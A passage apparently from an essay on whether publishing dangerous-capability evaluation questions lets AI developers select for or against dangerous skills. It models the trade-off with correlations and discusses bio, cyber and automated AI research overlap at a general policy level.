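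The company's choice also depends on how strongly it dislikes the dangerous skill. Suppose it would give up *w* points of general ability to avoid one point of the dangerous skill, and the correlation between the two is *c*. If both have the same spread, a run expected to have one more point of the dangerous skill is worth *c* − *w* more to the company. At a correlation of 0.7, a company that would give up only 0.3 points still picks the top scorer. One that would give up a full point picks the bottom scorer, which lowers the dangerous skill by 0.57 points and general ability by 0.40. If *w* equals *c*, the scores don't help the company choose.

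The exception is strongest for a large developer that tests its models' general ability thoroughly and cares at least a little about misuse. If the developer already knows exactly how capable each run is in general, the dangerous-skill score can't help it find a more capable one. It can use the score only to choose the least dangerous among runs of similar ability.

Outsiders can't easily check what a company wants, though. A dishonest company might train its models in a dangerous skill while denying it, and a military developer might do so openly. These developers would gain little from other companies' scores, but they could use published questions to choose between their own training runs.

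The exception also covers some dangerous skills better than others. Few legitimate customers need help making a pathogen deadlier, but many want help finding out why a biology experiment failed. Similarly, the skills for breaking into a computer system also help secure it. Automated AI research is the hardest case because it is one of the capabilities safety researchers most want to measure, and the leading companies are openly trying to build it.

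An evaluator could reduce the overlap by asking only about steps specific to misuse. But a person trying to build a weapon would also need help with ordinary laboratory work, such as growing cells or fixing a failed procedure. A test that left out those skills would help developers less, but it would also be a less accurate measure of how dangerous the model is.
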